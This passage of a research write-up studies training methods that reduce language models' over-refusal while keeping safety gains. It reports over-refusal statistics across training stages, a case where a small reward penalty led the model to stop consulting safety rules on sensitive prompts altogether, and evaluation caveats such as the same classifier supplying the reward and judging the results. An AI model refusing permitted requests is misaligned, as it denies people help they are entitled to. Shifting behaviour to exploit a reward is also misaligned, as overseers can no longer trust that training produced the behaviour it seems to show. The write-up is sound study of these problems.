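|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.9 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| One-sentence safety reminder | 84.2 | 12.7 | 40.9 |
| Lookup tool, no training | 96.6 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| After imitating examples | 97.2 | 15.0 | 43.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

The reminder and the untrained tool both made the model safer but also made it refuse more often. Reinforcement learning then removed most of the refusals and kept the safety gains, using a reward three times as large for a safe answer to a sensitive prompt as for a refusal.

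The final model's over-refusal rate was lower than the original model's only because of OR-Bench, which also supplied the sensitive training prompts. On each of the other four tests, the rate was slightly higher, rising from 3.2% to 5.6% on *XSTest*, for example. Qwen3Guard both supplied the training reward and judged the results. The improvement over the earlier stages is too large for these problems alone to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

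During reinforcement learning, the model came to favour consulting the rules over answering directly. Most sampled replies already consulted the rules, so they dominated the updates even when direct answers earned similar rewards. To correct this, the researchers multiplied each reply's advantage by a weight that is larger for the rarer behaviour. If six of the eight replies in a group consult the rules, each of those six gets a weight of about 0.85, and each of the two direct replies gets about 1.46.

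They had also tried subtracting 0.1 from the reward each time the model consulted the rules on a sensitive prompt. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped consulting them on such prompts altogether. This may be because GRPO rescales small differences in reward.

On Qwen3-4B, the reweighting improved general ability but not over-refusal. The average reasoning score rose from 76.5% with plain GRPO to 79.1%, and over-refusal rose from 4.4% to 6.0%.

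### How much of the counterweight remains

Kim and Kim come closest to using no counterweight, because they improved the model's judgement by deleting a sentence, but four-fifths of their training examples were still ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The trigger study and GOAL train on harmless prompts with helpful answers, and TARS and the lookup method reward helpful replies to such prompts. Contrastive refinement needs no answers in its first stage, but people still had to write and label the harmless prompts.

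These methods can change how much the exact weight matters. In the simple model from the start of this section, raising $w$ from 1/3 to 3 increases over-refusal by 67 points when $d$ is 1, by about 27 points when $d$ is 2, and by only 10 points, from 3.1% to 12.8%, when $d$ is 3. A poor choice of weight therefore does much less damage when the model separates the two kinds of request well.

A novelist and a poisoner can send exactly the same question, and without other context a model must treat them alike. Better training on the wording can't teach the model to tell them apart, so the developer still has to decide how much information is safe to give to both.
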